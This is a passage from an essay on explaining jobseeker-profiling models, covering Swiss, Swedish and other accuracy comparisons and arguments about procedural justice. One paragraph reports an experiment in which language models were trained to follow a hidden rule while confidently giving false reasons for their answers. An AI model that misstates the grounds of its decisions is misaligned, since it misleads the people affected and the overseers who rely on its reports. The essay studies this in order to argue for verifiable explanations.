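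Many different changes may reverse the same decision, so the provider of a counterfactual explanation can choose which one to report. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) discusses providers that choose the most convenient one. An office that told the clerk only that she would have avoided the course if she were under 55 would be telling the truth but hiding its mistake with the job record.

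Auditors have some ways to detect manipulated explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack with artificial files and tested a measure called AXE, which always rated the correct explanation above the manipulated ones. Other work suggests that no test can rule out manipulation in general. An office that uses an interpretable model could still mislead people by leaving embarrassing contributions out of its explanations, but anyone with the model and the file could recalculate the score and find the omission.

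### Explanations written by language models

An office could also have a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, write its explanations. These would be easier to read than a table of contributions, but whether they would be faithful depends on what the language model does.

If an interpretable model makes the prediction, the language model only has to put each attribute's contribution into words, and an official can check the text against the figures. Berman shows that software with a fixed template could do much the same. In one of his examples, a jobseeker reads that good labour-market conditions where she lives lowered her need for support by 3 points, while long unemployment raised it by 5 and her wish for part-time work raised it by 2.

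The risk is greater if the language model both makes the prediction and explains it. *Pando* (2026) tested this with language models that learned to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule, such as answering yes if a case had low oversight and a risk above 70. Some also learned to give the true reason after each answer, and others a false one. The models that learned to give false reasons explained their answers confidently but consistently wrongly, although the answers still followed the rule. A person who read only the explanations would have had no reason to doubt them.

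The researchers trained these models to give false reasons, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary language models do so. It does show that a model's ability to follow a rule is no evidence that it will describe the rule correctly. An office would need another way to check the reasons, and it may not have one if it cannot inspect how the model works.

### The Swiss comparison

If interpretable models were much less accurate than black boxes, using them to give faithful explanations would put more jobseekers in the wrong group. Räz tested whether they were on Swiss unemployment records from 2014 to 2019, which covered just over a million cases. He compared five models on the 57 attributes. Two were interpretable (logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine), and three were black boxes made of decision trees (a random forest, gradient boosting and XGBoost, a faster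 version of gradient boosting). He used the records up to 2018 to develop and adjust the models and kept the 2019 records for a final test.

His measure was the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, so it is useful when nobody has chosen one yet.

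| Model | Type | Average AUC, 2015–2018 | AUC, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Black box | 0.772 | 0.7619 |
| Gradient boosting | Black box | 0.769 | 0.7504 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable | 0.765 | 0.7593 |
| Random forest | Black box | 0.753 | 0.7435 |
| Logistic regression | Interpretable | 0.749 | 0.7589 |

In 2019, the boosting machine would have ranked about 759 of 1,000 such pairs correctly and XGBoost 762. In the earlier years the gap was larger, between six and nine pairs in a thousand. XGBoost ranked more pairs correctly every year, so the trade-off that Rudin doubted did exist, but it was small. The boosting machine also scored higher every year than the random forest, a type of model that several employment services use. Räz had limited the boosting machine to 30 pairs of attributes to keep it readable, and more pairs of attributes would have improved its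 score.

The 2019 results also weaken the case for the boosting machine. Logistic regression had been the weakest model in each of the previous four years, but in 2019 it was only 0.0004 behind the boosting machine and ahead of two of the black boxes. Räz suggests that gradient boosting may have fitted the earlier data too closely, but he has no explanation for the improvement in logistic regression. An office already using logistic regression would have gained almost nothing that year by switching to the boosting machine.

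The models' absolute scores are less reliable than their ranking. Räz could not establish when officials had entered some of the data, so a few attributes may contain information from after a person became unemployed. This would make every model score better than it would in use. Räz expects the ranking to stay roughly the same, since they all had the same data.

#### Fewer attributes

The full boosting machine has 57 curves and 30 pairs, which is a lot to explain. Räz therefore removed the least important attributes in steps of five and refitted the model each time, with one pair for every two attributes. Dropping up to a third of the attributes made little difference. Even a model with five attributes had an AUC of just under 0.74, so most of the predictive performance came from a few facts about each person.

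He then repeated the test over four years with 45, 30 and 15 attributes. The loss was small with 45 and larger with 30 and 15, although the model with 15 attributes still did better than logistic regression. He warns that this might not have held in 2019. A shorter model would be easier to explain, and the office would need to hold less information about people. The remaining choice is how many wrong predictions to accept in exchange for an explanation that people can follow.

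#### Smoother curves

A curve can accurately show how a model uses an attribute even when the pattern makes no sense. The boosting machine's curves for five numerical attributes, including age and previous income, had sudden jumps and spikes. The income curve dropped sharply and then shot up at the lowest incomes. A specialist whom Räz consulted thought these were artefacts, probably because the model had fitted chance patterns in the data.

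Two jobseekers near a spike in the curve could receive noticeably different predictions even if their incomes differ by only a few francs. An official could identify exactly which part of the curve was responsible but could not justify the difference. Räz treats this as a question of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment.

Räz removed the spikes by replacing the rough curves with smoothing splines, flexible lines that follow a curve's general trend. The smoothed income curve kept its overall shape but lost the jumps. Smoothing the curves of the 30-attribute model reduced its performance modestly in each of the four earlier years, with the largest loss in 2016.

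Smoothing requires judgement, because some jumps in a curve reflect real differences in risk. Räz thinks that features of the curves for age and for months of previous contributions very likely reflect the rules on who may receive benefits. If benefits last longer from a certain birthday, two people born a day apart may have different risks of drawing benefits for a year. A smooth curve would then assign them nearly the same risk and be wrong about both.

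Räz finds the curves hard to read, and Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the irregular surfaces boosting machines produce for pairs of attributes are too complex for people to interpret or compare with what they know about a subject. His alternative allows each pair only a simple shape with a single peak. On six data sets, it was about as accurate as standard models that add up one curve per attribute, and nearly as accurate as models that include pairs without this restriction. This supports Räz's finding that an office can simplify a model considerably without losing much accuracy.

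Räz's study shows that an office could produce faithful explanations of individual predictions with little loss of accuracy. His claim that such explanations are a kind of procedural justice depends on this. He did not test the explanations on jobseekers, and the study contains one invented example, a chart of the 15 largest contributions to a prediction.

### Accuracy in other countries

Sweden's employment service compared its deployed model with alternatives. The deployed model was a neural network that used 26 kinds of information and was trained on 1.1 million jobseeker profiles. According to Berman, it was right in 68 per cent of cases. A linear regression, the simplest alternative the service tried, was right in 66 per cent, and a small decision tree combined with six linear regressions was right in 74 per cent. On this evidence, the service could have had a model that was both more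 accurate and easier to explain.

These figures are percentages of correct classifications, so they are not comparable with Räz's AUC. They also depend on the assumption that each model assigns the same number of people to the programme. Berman notes that without that limit, admitting everyone would have been more accurate than using any of the models. The Swedish result is good evidence against the network but doesn't show much about how well interpretable models perform in general.

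Research on the Flemish service's tool found the opposite, that random forests and XGBoost clearly outperform interpretable models. Räz disputes this because the boosting machine beat the random forest in his own results. Both findings may be correct for their own data. The Flemish model uses many more variables, and a random forest may gain more from complicated combinations of these than from the facts recorded in the Swiss files. Testing the boosting machine on the Flemish data would help settle the matter.

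German evidence is closer to Räz's. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach et al., 2023) compared regression with machine learning on German jobseekers. Junquera and Kern cite it as evidence that flexible methods make little difference to how well a model ranks people.

Junquera and Kern's results for Catalonia suggest that the ranking of models depends on which jobseekers are tested. Among all the jobseekers they tested from 2022, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.742, the random forest 0.758 and gradient boosting 0.763. In a harder test, limited to people whom the service had already profiled with its rules and who had not taken part in a programme, logistic regression fell to 0.646, gradient boosting to 0.696 and the random forest to 0.735.

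The gap was even wider in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. In the harder test, the random forest's predictions were off by 3.7 percentage points on average and those of logistic regression by 12.3. If the clerk's model is badly calibrated, her table may accurately show how the model calculated a risk of 40 per cent even though about 28 per cent of people like her become long-term unemployed. Junquera and Kern give the example of a jobseeker who might move to another region if told her risk is 95 per cent, but not if told it is 55.

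They did not test an explainable boosting machine, so it is unclear whether one would have closed the gap. They built a small decision tree that imitated the random forest with good accuracy. If the office used the tree only to explain the forest, Rudin's objection would apply, since the tree would sometimes describe a decision that the forest had not made. If the office used the tree to make the predictions, the explanations would be faithful.

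Research outside employment services mostly finds a small gap. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed studies that compared neural networks with generalised additive models, the family that includes the boosting machine. They concluded that choosing the interpretable model often reduces performance only modestly, especially with smaller datasets. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new additive model that includes pairs of attributes on a large collection of prediction tasks. The model ranked in the top third of 32 methods for classification. They also found that additive models have an advantage when the data they make predictions on differ from the data they learned from. Employment services face this problem whenever the labour market changes.

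A newer kind of black box may widen the gap again. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many artificial tables, so they can make predictions from a new table with little or no further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees such as XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tested one of them, TabPFN-3, on 14 loan-default datasets. It had a higher AUC than CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree model in the study, on 13 of them. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' own report, ranks an enhanced version above AutoGluon, a system that combines many models.

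Models like TabPFN are harder to explain than boosted trees. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) found some recognisable structure inside an earlier version of TabPFN, but reports that researchers still understand very little about how such models arrive at their predictions. An office that adopted one would have to rely on after-the-fact explanations, despite their faults.

Räz did not include a tabular foundation model, and gains on loan records may not carry over to unemployment records, which omit much of what determines a person's job prospects. If they did carry over, an office would have to weigh a few more correct predictions in every hundred against being able to tell each jobseeker truthfully how it reached its prediction about her.

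## The argument that showing this is procedural justice

Near the end of his study, Räz claims in a single sentence that interpretability provides a kind of procedural justice by showing how a model uses jobseekers' attributes. He cites Miller's encyclopedia entry on justice and adds that this matters particularly to jobseekers, but he does not argue for the claim. Readers have to reconstruct the argument from that entry and the rest of the study.

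The sentence credits the model, but a model alone shows jobseekers nothing. An office could use a logistic regression for years without telling anyone what was in it. The claim makes sense only if the office also gives people their individual explanations. It then rests on four premises:

1. A procedure can treat people justly or unjustly apart from its result.
2. Treating people justly includes letting them know the grounds on which an agency judges them.
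3. Where a prediction affects the decision, those grounds include how the model used their attributes.
4. A faithful individual explanation conveys those grounds.

If all four are true, an agency treats people more justly in one respect when it gives them faithful individual explanations, even if every prediction and decision stays the same. The clerk has to attend a course because her predicted risk was 40 per cent and the threshold was 35 per cent. According to the argument, the office treats her better if it shows her the table of contributions than if it sends her only the date of the course. It may still treat her unjustly in other respects, which is presumably why Räz wrote "a kind of".

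### Respect and protection

People who think an agency should disclose its grounds may have either of two reasons. One is respect. The clerk can understand reasons and respond to them, so an office that makes decisions about her without explaining them treats her like an object. The other is protection. If she knows the grounds, she can catch mistakes, and officials have less scope to abuse their power.

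When an explanation is useless to the person receiving it, respect is a stronger reason to give it than protection is. Suppose the clerk's file is accurate, the threshold is sensible and she doesn't intend to appeal. Protection then gives the office little reason to explain her prediction, except to keep up a practice that helps other people, but respect gives it as much reason as before. If explanations are to count as procedural justice whatever they achieve, Räz's claim has to rest on respect. He also mentions that jobseekers could use explanations to change their behaviour or contest predictions, but those are forms of protection.

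In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) find the same division in theories about courts and apply those theories to judges who use AI. The legal scholar Richard Posner wanted procedures to minimise the combined cost of wrong decisions and of running the courts. On his view, an explanation is worth giving only if the errors it prevents would cost more than giving it, so minor cases might go without one. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people have a right to a correct decision even if society would gain from a wrong one, but he too valued procedures for the correct decisions they produce. Jeremy Waldron, by contrast, bases the right to take part in a trial on the idea that a person is not a thing to be decided upon. Metikoš and van Domselaar also cite work on "hermeneutic harm", which people suffer when they cannot make sense of an important decision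 about them, even if the decision is correct.

Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, takes a similar view of AI in general. People usually value explanations for what they lead to, such as trust or accountability, but he argues that they are also valuable in themselves, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He gives three arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualisation, and considers each sufficient. The argument from knowledge seems closest to what Räz needs, since the clerk can know how the office judged her even if she has no part in the decision.

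Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision-makers have "duties of consideration" towards the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. These duties govern how officials decide, and they are both epistemic (about knowledge and belief) and practical. If a caseworker sends the clerk on a course without being able to see that the prediction about her rests partly on a missing job record, the caseworker has arguably failed to consider her case properly, whether or not anyone explains the decision to her. This is a good reason for offices to use interpretable models, but it concerns what caseworkers can see more than what jobseekers learn.

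*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the most developed argument from protection. Vredenburgh begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He cannot obey rules he does not know or contest a decision without knowing its basis. Her real-world example is a secret and complex model that Washington, D.C., used to evaluate teachers. The city dismissed some of them based on its scores, and they could find nobody to explain why.

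Vredenburgh calls what these people lack "informed self-advocacy". It includes being able to tell rule-makers about one's interests, plan one's life around the rules, and hold officials to account for mistakes and unfairness. For her, a right protects an important and widespread interest from a standing threat by limiting what decision-makers may do. It must protect the interest better than the alternatives would, and the burden it imposes must be tolerable. She thinks a right to explanations meets these conditions in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. An unemployment office is such an institution, because a jobseeker who needs benefits cannot go to a competitor.

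The philosopher Seth Lazar makes a related argument about political power in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. According to a summary of the paper, people must be able to know how those in power govern them and to challenge it if necessary, and opaque computer systems may make this impossible. Lazar is concerned with the public as a whole, so publishing the model might address this concern better than a private letter to each jobseeker.

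Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) disagree with Vredenburgh, arguing in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Räz's claim could survive even if they are right, because he says explanations provide a kind of justice, not that jobseekers have a right to them. An office may treat people more justly by doing something nobody could demand of it. The claim would then give agencies a reason to prefer interpretable models, but one they could weigh against cost and accuracy.

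### A sealed but accurate predictor

In *Procedural Justice*, Solum considers and rejects the view that procedures matter only for their results. A fair procedure seems little comfort to someone who has lost a case she should have won, so a procedure may seem just to the extent that it gets things right. Even on this view, he notes, accuracy cannot be the only consideration, because a court system that never made a mistake would still be monstrous if everyone with a dispute had to spend their whole life on it.

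*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes several philosophers who take a similar view of AI. One of them, Alex London, points out that doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone understood why they worked. He concludes that it would be wrong to choose a less accurate medical system because it is easier to explain, since patients would suffer from the additional mistakes.

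Suppose a company offers the employment office a predictor that is correct for 98 of every 100 jobseekers, but nobody can find out how it works. Räz's model was correct for 63 of every 100 at the threshold he used as an illustration. If the office refused the new predictor so that it could go on printing tables of contributions, it would send many people on courses they did not need and leave others without help. That would be hard to defend, even to the jobseekers the office wanted to respect.

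The example shows that respect can be outweighed, but not that it counts for nothing. A fairer test compares two offices that are right equally often, one with a sealed box and one with a model it explains to everybody. If only results matter, jobseekers have no reason to prefer the open office, but many people probably would. A defender of results can reply that these people do not really believe the sealed box is as accurate, because secrecy so often hides mistakes in ordinary life. This reply is somewhat persuasive, and it makes intuitions about the two offices weak evidence for Räz's position.

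Solum offers a better argument that does not depend on such intuitions. A legal decision settles who was right and also directs what people must do afterwards. He argues that rules and orders have legitimate authority over people only if those people had a meaningful chance to participate in the proceedings. An order to attend a course needs this authority because it works only if the clerk goes. The box's accuracy would give the office a good reason to issue the order, but on Solum's view the clerk would have no reason to accept it as binding without that chance. His theory is about participation in civil courts, so it supports explanations only to the extent that people need them to participate.

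Buijsman also questions whether an accurate opaque system would lead to accurate decisions, since a person usually acts on the prediction. He cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer, whereas people in other experiments trusted AI too much. Explanations might help people judge when to follow a prediction, but Buijsman concedes that the common kinds have so far made little difference in experiments. He accepts that if an opaque system still led to better decisions, someone who cared only about results would have no objection to it.

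The Swiss choice is much less stark than the one between the sealed box and an explained model. In Räz's 2019 test, the best black box ranked about three more pairs of jobseekers correctly in every thousand than the explainable boosting machine did. Because this loss of accuracy is small, respect would not need to count for much to justify the interpretable model.

### A published lottery

Lotteries seem to be a counterexample to the premise that just treatment includes telling people the grounds on which an agency judges them. Suppose 1,200 jobseekers have equally good claims to 1,000 places on a voluntary course. The office announces that it will draw lots, and the clerk loses. Nothing about her explains why she lost, so the office cannot give her an individual explanation, but it has not treated her unjustly.

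The premise still holds because it covers only cases in which an agency assesses people, and the office did not assess her. The office has also told her the full reason she lost, which is chance. If it had drawn lots in secret and written to say that a careful assessment had ranked her below the others, she could rightly complain that it had misled her about its grounds, even though the lottery was fair.

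Publishing a lottery does not make it appropriate. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a hospital that uses coin flips to order the queue for donated organs. By chance, the patients at the front are all white and those behind them are all black. They think one could defend the order by pointing to the neutral process, but they doubt that patients should ordinarily get organs by chance. Some patients need a transplant more urgently than others or are more likely to survive it. Drawing lots for the course is fair only if the 1,200 jobseekers have equal claims.

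### The double standard

Human officials also make decisions for reasons others cannot see. A caseworker may send the clerk on a course because of her accent or because the previous client was rude, then write in the file that she lacks recent experience. If the law accepts stated reasons from people, it may seem unfair to demand more from a model.

John Zerilli and colleagues made this argument in 2019, using judges as their example. As Metikoš and van Domselaar describe it, a judge's mood or upbringing may influence a judgment without appearing in it. The parties contest the facts and reasons the judge gives, without examining the judge's brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that requiring an AI system to reveal its inner workings would be a double standard, and that after-the-fact explanations should be enough because they provide the sort of reasons people ordinarily debate.

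Babic and colleagues describe appeals in a similar way. An American appeal court reviews whether the reasons the trial judge gave support the decision. It does not ordinarily ask whether those reasons caused the decision, or whether the judge, as a former prosecutor, was biased in favour of the police.

This comparison supports black-box models less than it appears to. A judge's reasons are meant to justify the judgment, so an appeal court can assess them without knowing what went on in the judge's mind, and may overturn the judgment if they are bad. A list of contributions from LIME describes how much the model counted age and a missing job. It isn't meant to justify the decision, and the description may be false. The clerk could show that the missing job was a mistake, and the office could then discover that the model had hardly used it.

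Judges and caseworkers also commit themselves when they give reasons. A caseworker who tells the clerk that the course is for people without recent work has to justify excusing the next jobseeker without recent work. An after-the-fact explanation does not constrain a model in this way, because it has no effect on the model's next prediction.

Scale is another difference. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people on one caseload, whereas a mistake in a model can affect every jobseeker in the country. Metikoš and van Domselaar make the same point about courts and conclude that people need more effective ways to contest a widely used system.

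The most direct reply, though, is that a standard can reasonably depend on what is possible. Nobody can list how much each consideration weighed in a caseworker's mind, but an office can do this for a boosting machine with almost no effort, so asking for it is not a double standard. This reply works only where a good interpretable model exists, as it does for the Swiss records. Where none exists, the argument of Zerilli and colleagues is much stronger.

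The argument also raises a difficulty for the respect version of Räz's claim. Metikoš and van Domselaar suggest that a theory based purely on dignity may not need faithful explanations. If respect means giving people reasons they can discuss, a plausible approximation may be enough. The same may be true of theories that emphasise whether officials seem caring and fair. But catching errors requires faithful explanations, because contesting the wrong attribute achieves nothing.

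Respect could therefore support explanations without supporting interpretable models. An approximate explanation may be enough if respect requires only a conversation, but not if it requires the office to tell the clerk the actual grounds on which it judged her. Räz's argument needs the stricter requirement, which is also more plausible, since people who discover that officials gave them a convenient story do not usually feel respected. Metikoš and van Domselaar reach a similar conclusion. They favour a theory that emphasises equal treatment, but they also require faithful explanations of the particular case, because people could otherwise feel well treated while the injustice continued.

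### The legal rule as the ground

A lawyer might object that the ground of the decision is the clerk's predicted risk, not her attributes. A regulation requires people with a predicted risk above 35 per cent to attend the course, and hers is 40 per cent. Her age and her missing job are only evidence that the regulation applies to her. Similarly, when the police fine a driver for speeding, the ground is the speed, and they do not have to explain how the radar works.

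Other instruments can measure a car's speed, however, whereas the clerk's predicted risk exists only as the model's output. Another model, equally good on average, might have put her at 30 per cent, and neither figure could be called the correct measurement. The regulation in effect refers to whatever the office's model calculates, so the way the model weighs her attributes is part of the rule. If a parliament passed a law that gave people points for being over 55 and for having no recent job, and sent everyone above a certain total on a course, age would clearly be one of the grounds.

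Vredenburgh gives a different reason for concentrating on rules. She thinks people are entitled to a high-level description of the rules and the main reasons for them, but do not usually need to know how a particular output came about. Her example is the system the Australian government used to look for overpaid benefits. It spread people's yearly income evenly over the year, so it often sent demands for money to people with seasonal work, who had earned nothing in some fortnights. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could see what had gone wrong in their own cases without individual explanations.

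This worked because the rule was simple and people knew what they had earned. The clerk is in a weaker position, because she would not learn from a published list of weights that the office had failed to record her last job. She would learn this from an individual explanation, since it starts from the data the office used.

Vredenburgh is reluctant to require personalised explanations mainly because of their cost. Officials would have to document every decision in detail and adapt each explanation to its recipient. She therefore proposes general explanations, together with free experts who can help people apply them. Most of this expense disappears with an interpretable model, because software can read the contributions directly from the model and print them. Cost is then no reason for an office to withhold them, although jobseekers might still need an expert's help to understand them.

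She is more permissive than Räz about black boxes. She allows an agency to decide with a complex algorithm and explain it with simpler rules that are approximately true, a practice Rudin objected to. But she says that false explanations are useless or harmful. Where a decision has high stakes and distributes harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to understand how to comply with the rules. Compulsory measures that affect someone's benefits seem to fit this description better than a place on a voluntary course.

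Buijsman thinks officials must be able to explain the final decision, but could use an opaque system in a supporting role if they could justify the decision without referring to it. For example, a caseworker might use predictions only to decide whom to interview first, and then send the clerk on a course because her accounting qualification was out of date. The clerk's attributes would be part of the explanation for her early interview, but not for the course. If the caseworker approved whatever the computer suggested, the prediction would be the real reason for the decision, whatever reason appeared in the file. The premise about attributes is therefore true to the extent that the prediction actually affects the decision, whether or not an official signs the form.

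### A published surname rule

The remaining premise is that a faithful individual explanation gives the grounds of a decision. Suppose an office awards places on a popular course by points, and deducts ten points from anyone whose surname begins with a letter from N to Z. It publishes this rule and tells everyone how they scored. The clerk's surname begins with S, and she misses a place by four points. Her explanation is short, faithful and easy to understand, but the office has plainly treated her unjustly.

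Babic and colleagues similarly imagine a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs that reduces patients' chances of receiving one if they drive a red sports car. Understanding this system would make people trust it less. Babic and colleagues conclude that explanations are neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification instead.

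They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. For example, a man who thinks he may have a blood-borne disease donates blood to find out, because this is less trouble than seeing his doctor. His motive explains why he donated but does not justify it, since a test at the doctor's would have put nobody else at risk. Similarly, the clerk's table shows that her age raised her score by 0.6, but not why age should count.

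The distinction is sound, but explanations still matter. The clerk cannot ask the office to justify using surnames unless she knows that it uses them. Without the explanation, the office could justify the system in general terms, say by pointing out that it gives priority to people with the greatest need, and never mention the alphabet. Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models for critical decisions where they are available. They mainly object to after-the-fact explanations and to the idea that an agency should not use a model unless it can explain it. They disagree with Räz more about cases that depend on images or long texts than about the Swiss case, where an interpretable model was available.

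The surname rule supports the protection version of Räz's argument better than the respect version. People would notice such a rule at once, newspapers would ridicule it and the office would have to drop it. It is harder to say that the office respects the clerk by announcing that it will penalise her for her name. Penalising her in secret does seem worse, since the office would then be deceiving her as well. But that makes the respect in an explanation rather modest, because an explanation removes only the wrong of keeping people in the dark and leaves the others.

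A surname is no more relevant to a course than a lottery ticket. If the office used the alphabet once, to choose between people with equal claims, the rule would be close to a lottery. Using the alphabet becomes unjust because it overrides differences that matter and disadvantages the same people every time. To judge whether the office may use an attribute, people therefore need to know both how the office uses it and what it is supposed to show.

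Vredenburgh makes a similar point with the case of Kyle Behm, an American who was rejected for several low-skilled jobs he was qualified for, all of which required personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest category. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and complained to the authorities. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have complained, because they cannot tell from a score what it stands for or whether it is a good guide to anything. They need to know the rule and the reasons for thinking it appropriate.

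The clerk's table would be more useful if the office added such reasons. Beside the 0.3 for having no recent job, the office might note that in earlier years jobseekers without recent work were more likely to stay on benefits for twelve months. It would also have to explain why it sends people at high risk on a course, for instance because the course had helped similar people find work. The statistical part can come from the model, but the rest has to come from the people who chose the threshold and the course.

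### Explanation without a hearing

Solum's theory requires notice and an opportunity to be heard. An individual explanation is a good form of notice because it tells the clerk what the office decided and on what grounds. But even if it also gives the reasons for those grounds, it gives her no opportunity to reply.

Metikoš and van Domselaar adopt a definition of voice from the legal scholar Denise Meyerson and the philosopher Catriona Mackenzie. On this definition, voice requires officials to be willing to listen attentively, even when a person's views cannot change the outcome. An explanation can help people use their voice by giving them something specific to discuss. This is one reason Metikoš and van Domselaar prefer explanations of the particular case to general descriptions of a system. An account of how a neural network processes text is of little help to a person worried about her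 benefits.

Critics describe listening that can never change anything as procedural fetishism. Officials could go through the motions of explaining and listening, and so make a system seem respectable while it kept making the same mistakes. Metikoš and van Domselaar accept this criticism of theories that value only the process. They want people to have an effective chance to correct errors, and they point out that not everyone has the time, money or knowledge to use it. A court that relies on AI should therefore help people contest that use.

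A person contesting a prediction can also contest the rule behind it. Buijsman describes a framework by Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer in which people can propose a different boundary between the cases a system decides one way and those it decides the other. The framework then tests the proposal against the existing boundary. The clerk might propose that a missing job should count for less if someone had worked continuously for twenty years before it. Buijsman thinks this could be valuable but is difficult to apply to a black box, because nobody knows exactly where its boundaries are. With a boosting machine, the office could look up the relevant curve, change it and see who would be affected.

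An individual explanation therefore conveys only part of what the clerk needs to know, and gives her no power to act on it. This is enough to support a modest reading of Räz's claim, that telling people how an agency used their attributes is one part of treating them justly, but not the stronger claim that an interpretable model makes a procedure just. Vredenburgh accepts a similar limit to the right to explanation, which she regards as one of several rights that depend on each other. If the state refuses someone benefits and there is no appeals process, they cannot use an explanation to overturn the decision, and an appeals process is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal.

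## What citizens can do with an explanation

An explanation of an individual decision may help a citizen use the power she already has over her case, though it gives her no additional power. She could use it to understand the decision, contest it or decide what to do next. These uses require different information, so an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

### Understanding, contesting and adapting

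To understand why she has to attend the course, the clerk needs to know what the office predicted, which of her attributes raised or lowered the prediction, and where the threshold was. People can often manage with less because they fill the gaps from common knowledge. In an example from *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, a doctor who recommends a flu vaccination to an 80-year-old because of the patient's age does not need to add that flu is more dangerous for old people. With a statistical model, the missing step may be one that nobody would guess. In the Swiss records, the risk of long-term unemployment did not simply rise or fall with previous income, so a jobseeker who knew only that her income had counted might well guess wrongly whether it had raised or lowered her predicted risk.

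Contesting the decision requires more information, and how much depends on what went wrong. If the office has a fact wrong, such as a job missing from the clerk's record, she needs to see the values it used. She also needs the threshold, or some other way to find out whether a correction would change the decision. If she thinks the model gives a fact the wrong weight, she needs to know how much that fact raised or lowered her estimated risk. She might object that a wage above 6,000 francs should not raise her risk, but her table shows that she would have to attend the course even without that increase.

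Sometimes the problem is that the model does not use a relevant fact, such as a firm job offer. To notice this, the clerk needs a complete list of the model's attributes. If the list includes only the most important ones, the clerk cannot tell whether a missing fact made little difference or was never used.

A citizen may also need expert knowledge to contest a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. He can make this objection only if he knows why the model associates veganism with fatigue and how his illness affects iron levels.

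Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision from "recourse", which means finding out what to change to get a better decision next time. A person seeking recourse assumes the decision was right, whereas a person contesting it suspects a mistake. They usually need to know about different attributes too. A rejected job applicant seeking recourse can follow the advice to do another internship. Learning that she would have got an interview if she were white doesn't tell her anything she can change, but it gives her strong grounds for a complaint.

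The clerk's table does little to help her decide what to do next. She cannot change her age or previous wage, she is already looking for a job, and her command of the language counts in her favour. A model that included her qualifications might reveal more steps she could take.

People can easily change some attributes without affecting their prospects. The Danish decision tree, for instance, gave a high predicted risk to everyone who was not confident of finding work. A jobseeker who knew this and wanted more support could say that she was not confident. Agencies sometimes keep models secret for this reason. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Algorithmic Tools in Public Employment Services* that the Polish authorities saw jobseekers' knowledge of the profiling system as an obstacle to running it efficiently. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are usually better at exploiting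 such knowledge, so openness could increase inequality. The risk of manipulation is smaller when a model relies on the office's own records instead of jobseekers' answers.

### The Swedish letters

Sweden's employment service sent jobseekers explanations that were of little help for any of these uses. In 2020 it launched Prepare and Match, a programme in which jobseekers receive guidance or training from a provider they choose, and in 2021 it extended the programme to the whole country. The service intended the programme for people who needed a moderate amount of help, so it could refuse a place to someone with very good or very poor job prospects.

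A neural network estimated each person's chance of having a job within six months. It used 26 kinds of information, including the person's age, gender, education and previous unemployment, and the levels of unemployment, income, education and citizenship in their postal area. The system combined this estimate with how long the person had been out of work, and used thresholds to sort people into three groups: too near to the job market, suitable for the programme, and too far away.

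Software generated the explanation from a template, and the service instructed caseworkers not to change it. According to the letter, the service had compared the person's information with statistics to assess how close they were to the job market. The letter then listed the four factors that had contributed most, which in one case were the length of the person's unemployment, their unemployment history, their city and their working time. People who did not get a place received written reasons only if they asked for them.

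The letter did not give the value of any factor or say whether it had counted for or against the person. Someone who read "city of residence" could not tell whether moving would help. The phrase about being near to the job market was also unclear, since a reader could take it to mean distance in kilometres. Jobseekers could at least find the 26 kinds of information on the service's website, which would have helped them notice that something relevant was missing.

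The list of factors could also mislead people. The service always put the length of unemployment first, but for people who had been out of work for a long time, a few more months made little difference to the outcome, and the estimated chance of a job probably mattered more. The service ranked the other factors with LIME, which is generally unreliable. LIME also ranked them by their effect on the estimated chance of a job, while the letter presented them as reasons for the whole decision.

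Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old who has been unemployed for two weeks and has an estimated 40 per cent chance of finding a job. The thresholds class this person as too near to the job market. If being 50 considerably lowered the estimate, LIME ranks age as important, and the letter lists it among the factors behind the assessment. The jobseeker will naturally conclude that the service saw their age as an advantage. In fact, their age counted towards getting a place, but their short unemployment outweighed it. If they appealed on the grounds that employers rarely hire people of 50, they would be raising something the model had already taken into account.

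The letters also left out the thresholds, which depended partly on the service's budget. The service adjusted the thresholds from time to time to meet its targets for participant numbers. A jobseeker could therefore lose a place because the service had moved a threshold, and then receive a letter attributing the decision to their age and city. The jobseeker would have been wrong to look for the cause in their own circumstances.

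#### Two better explanations

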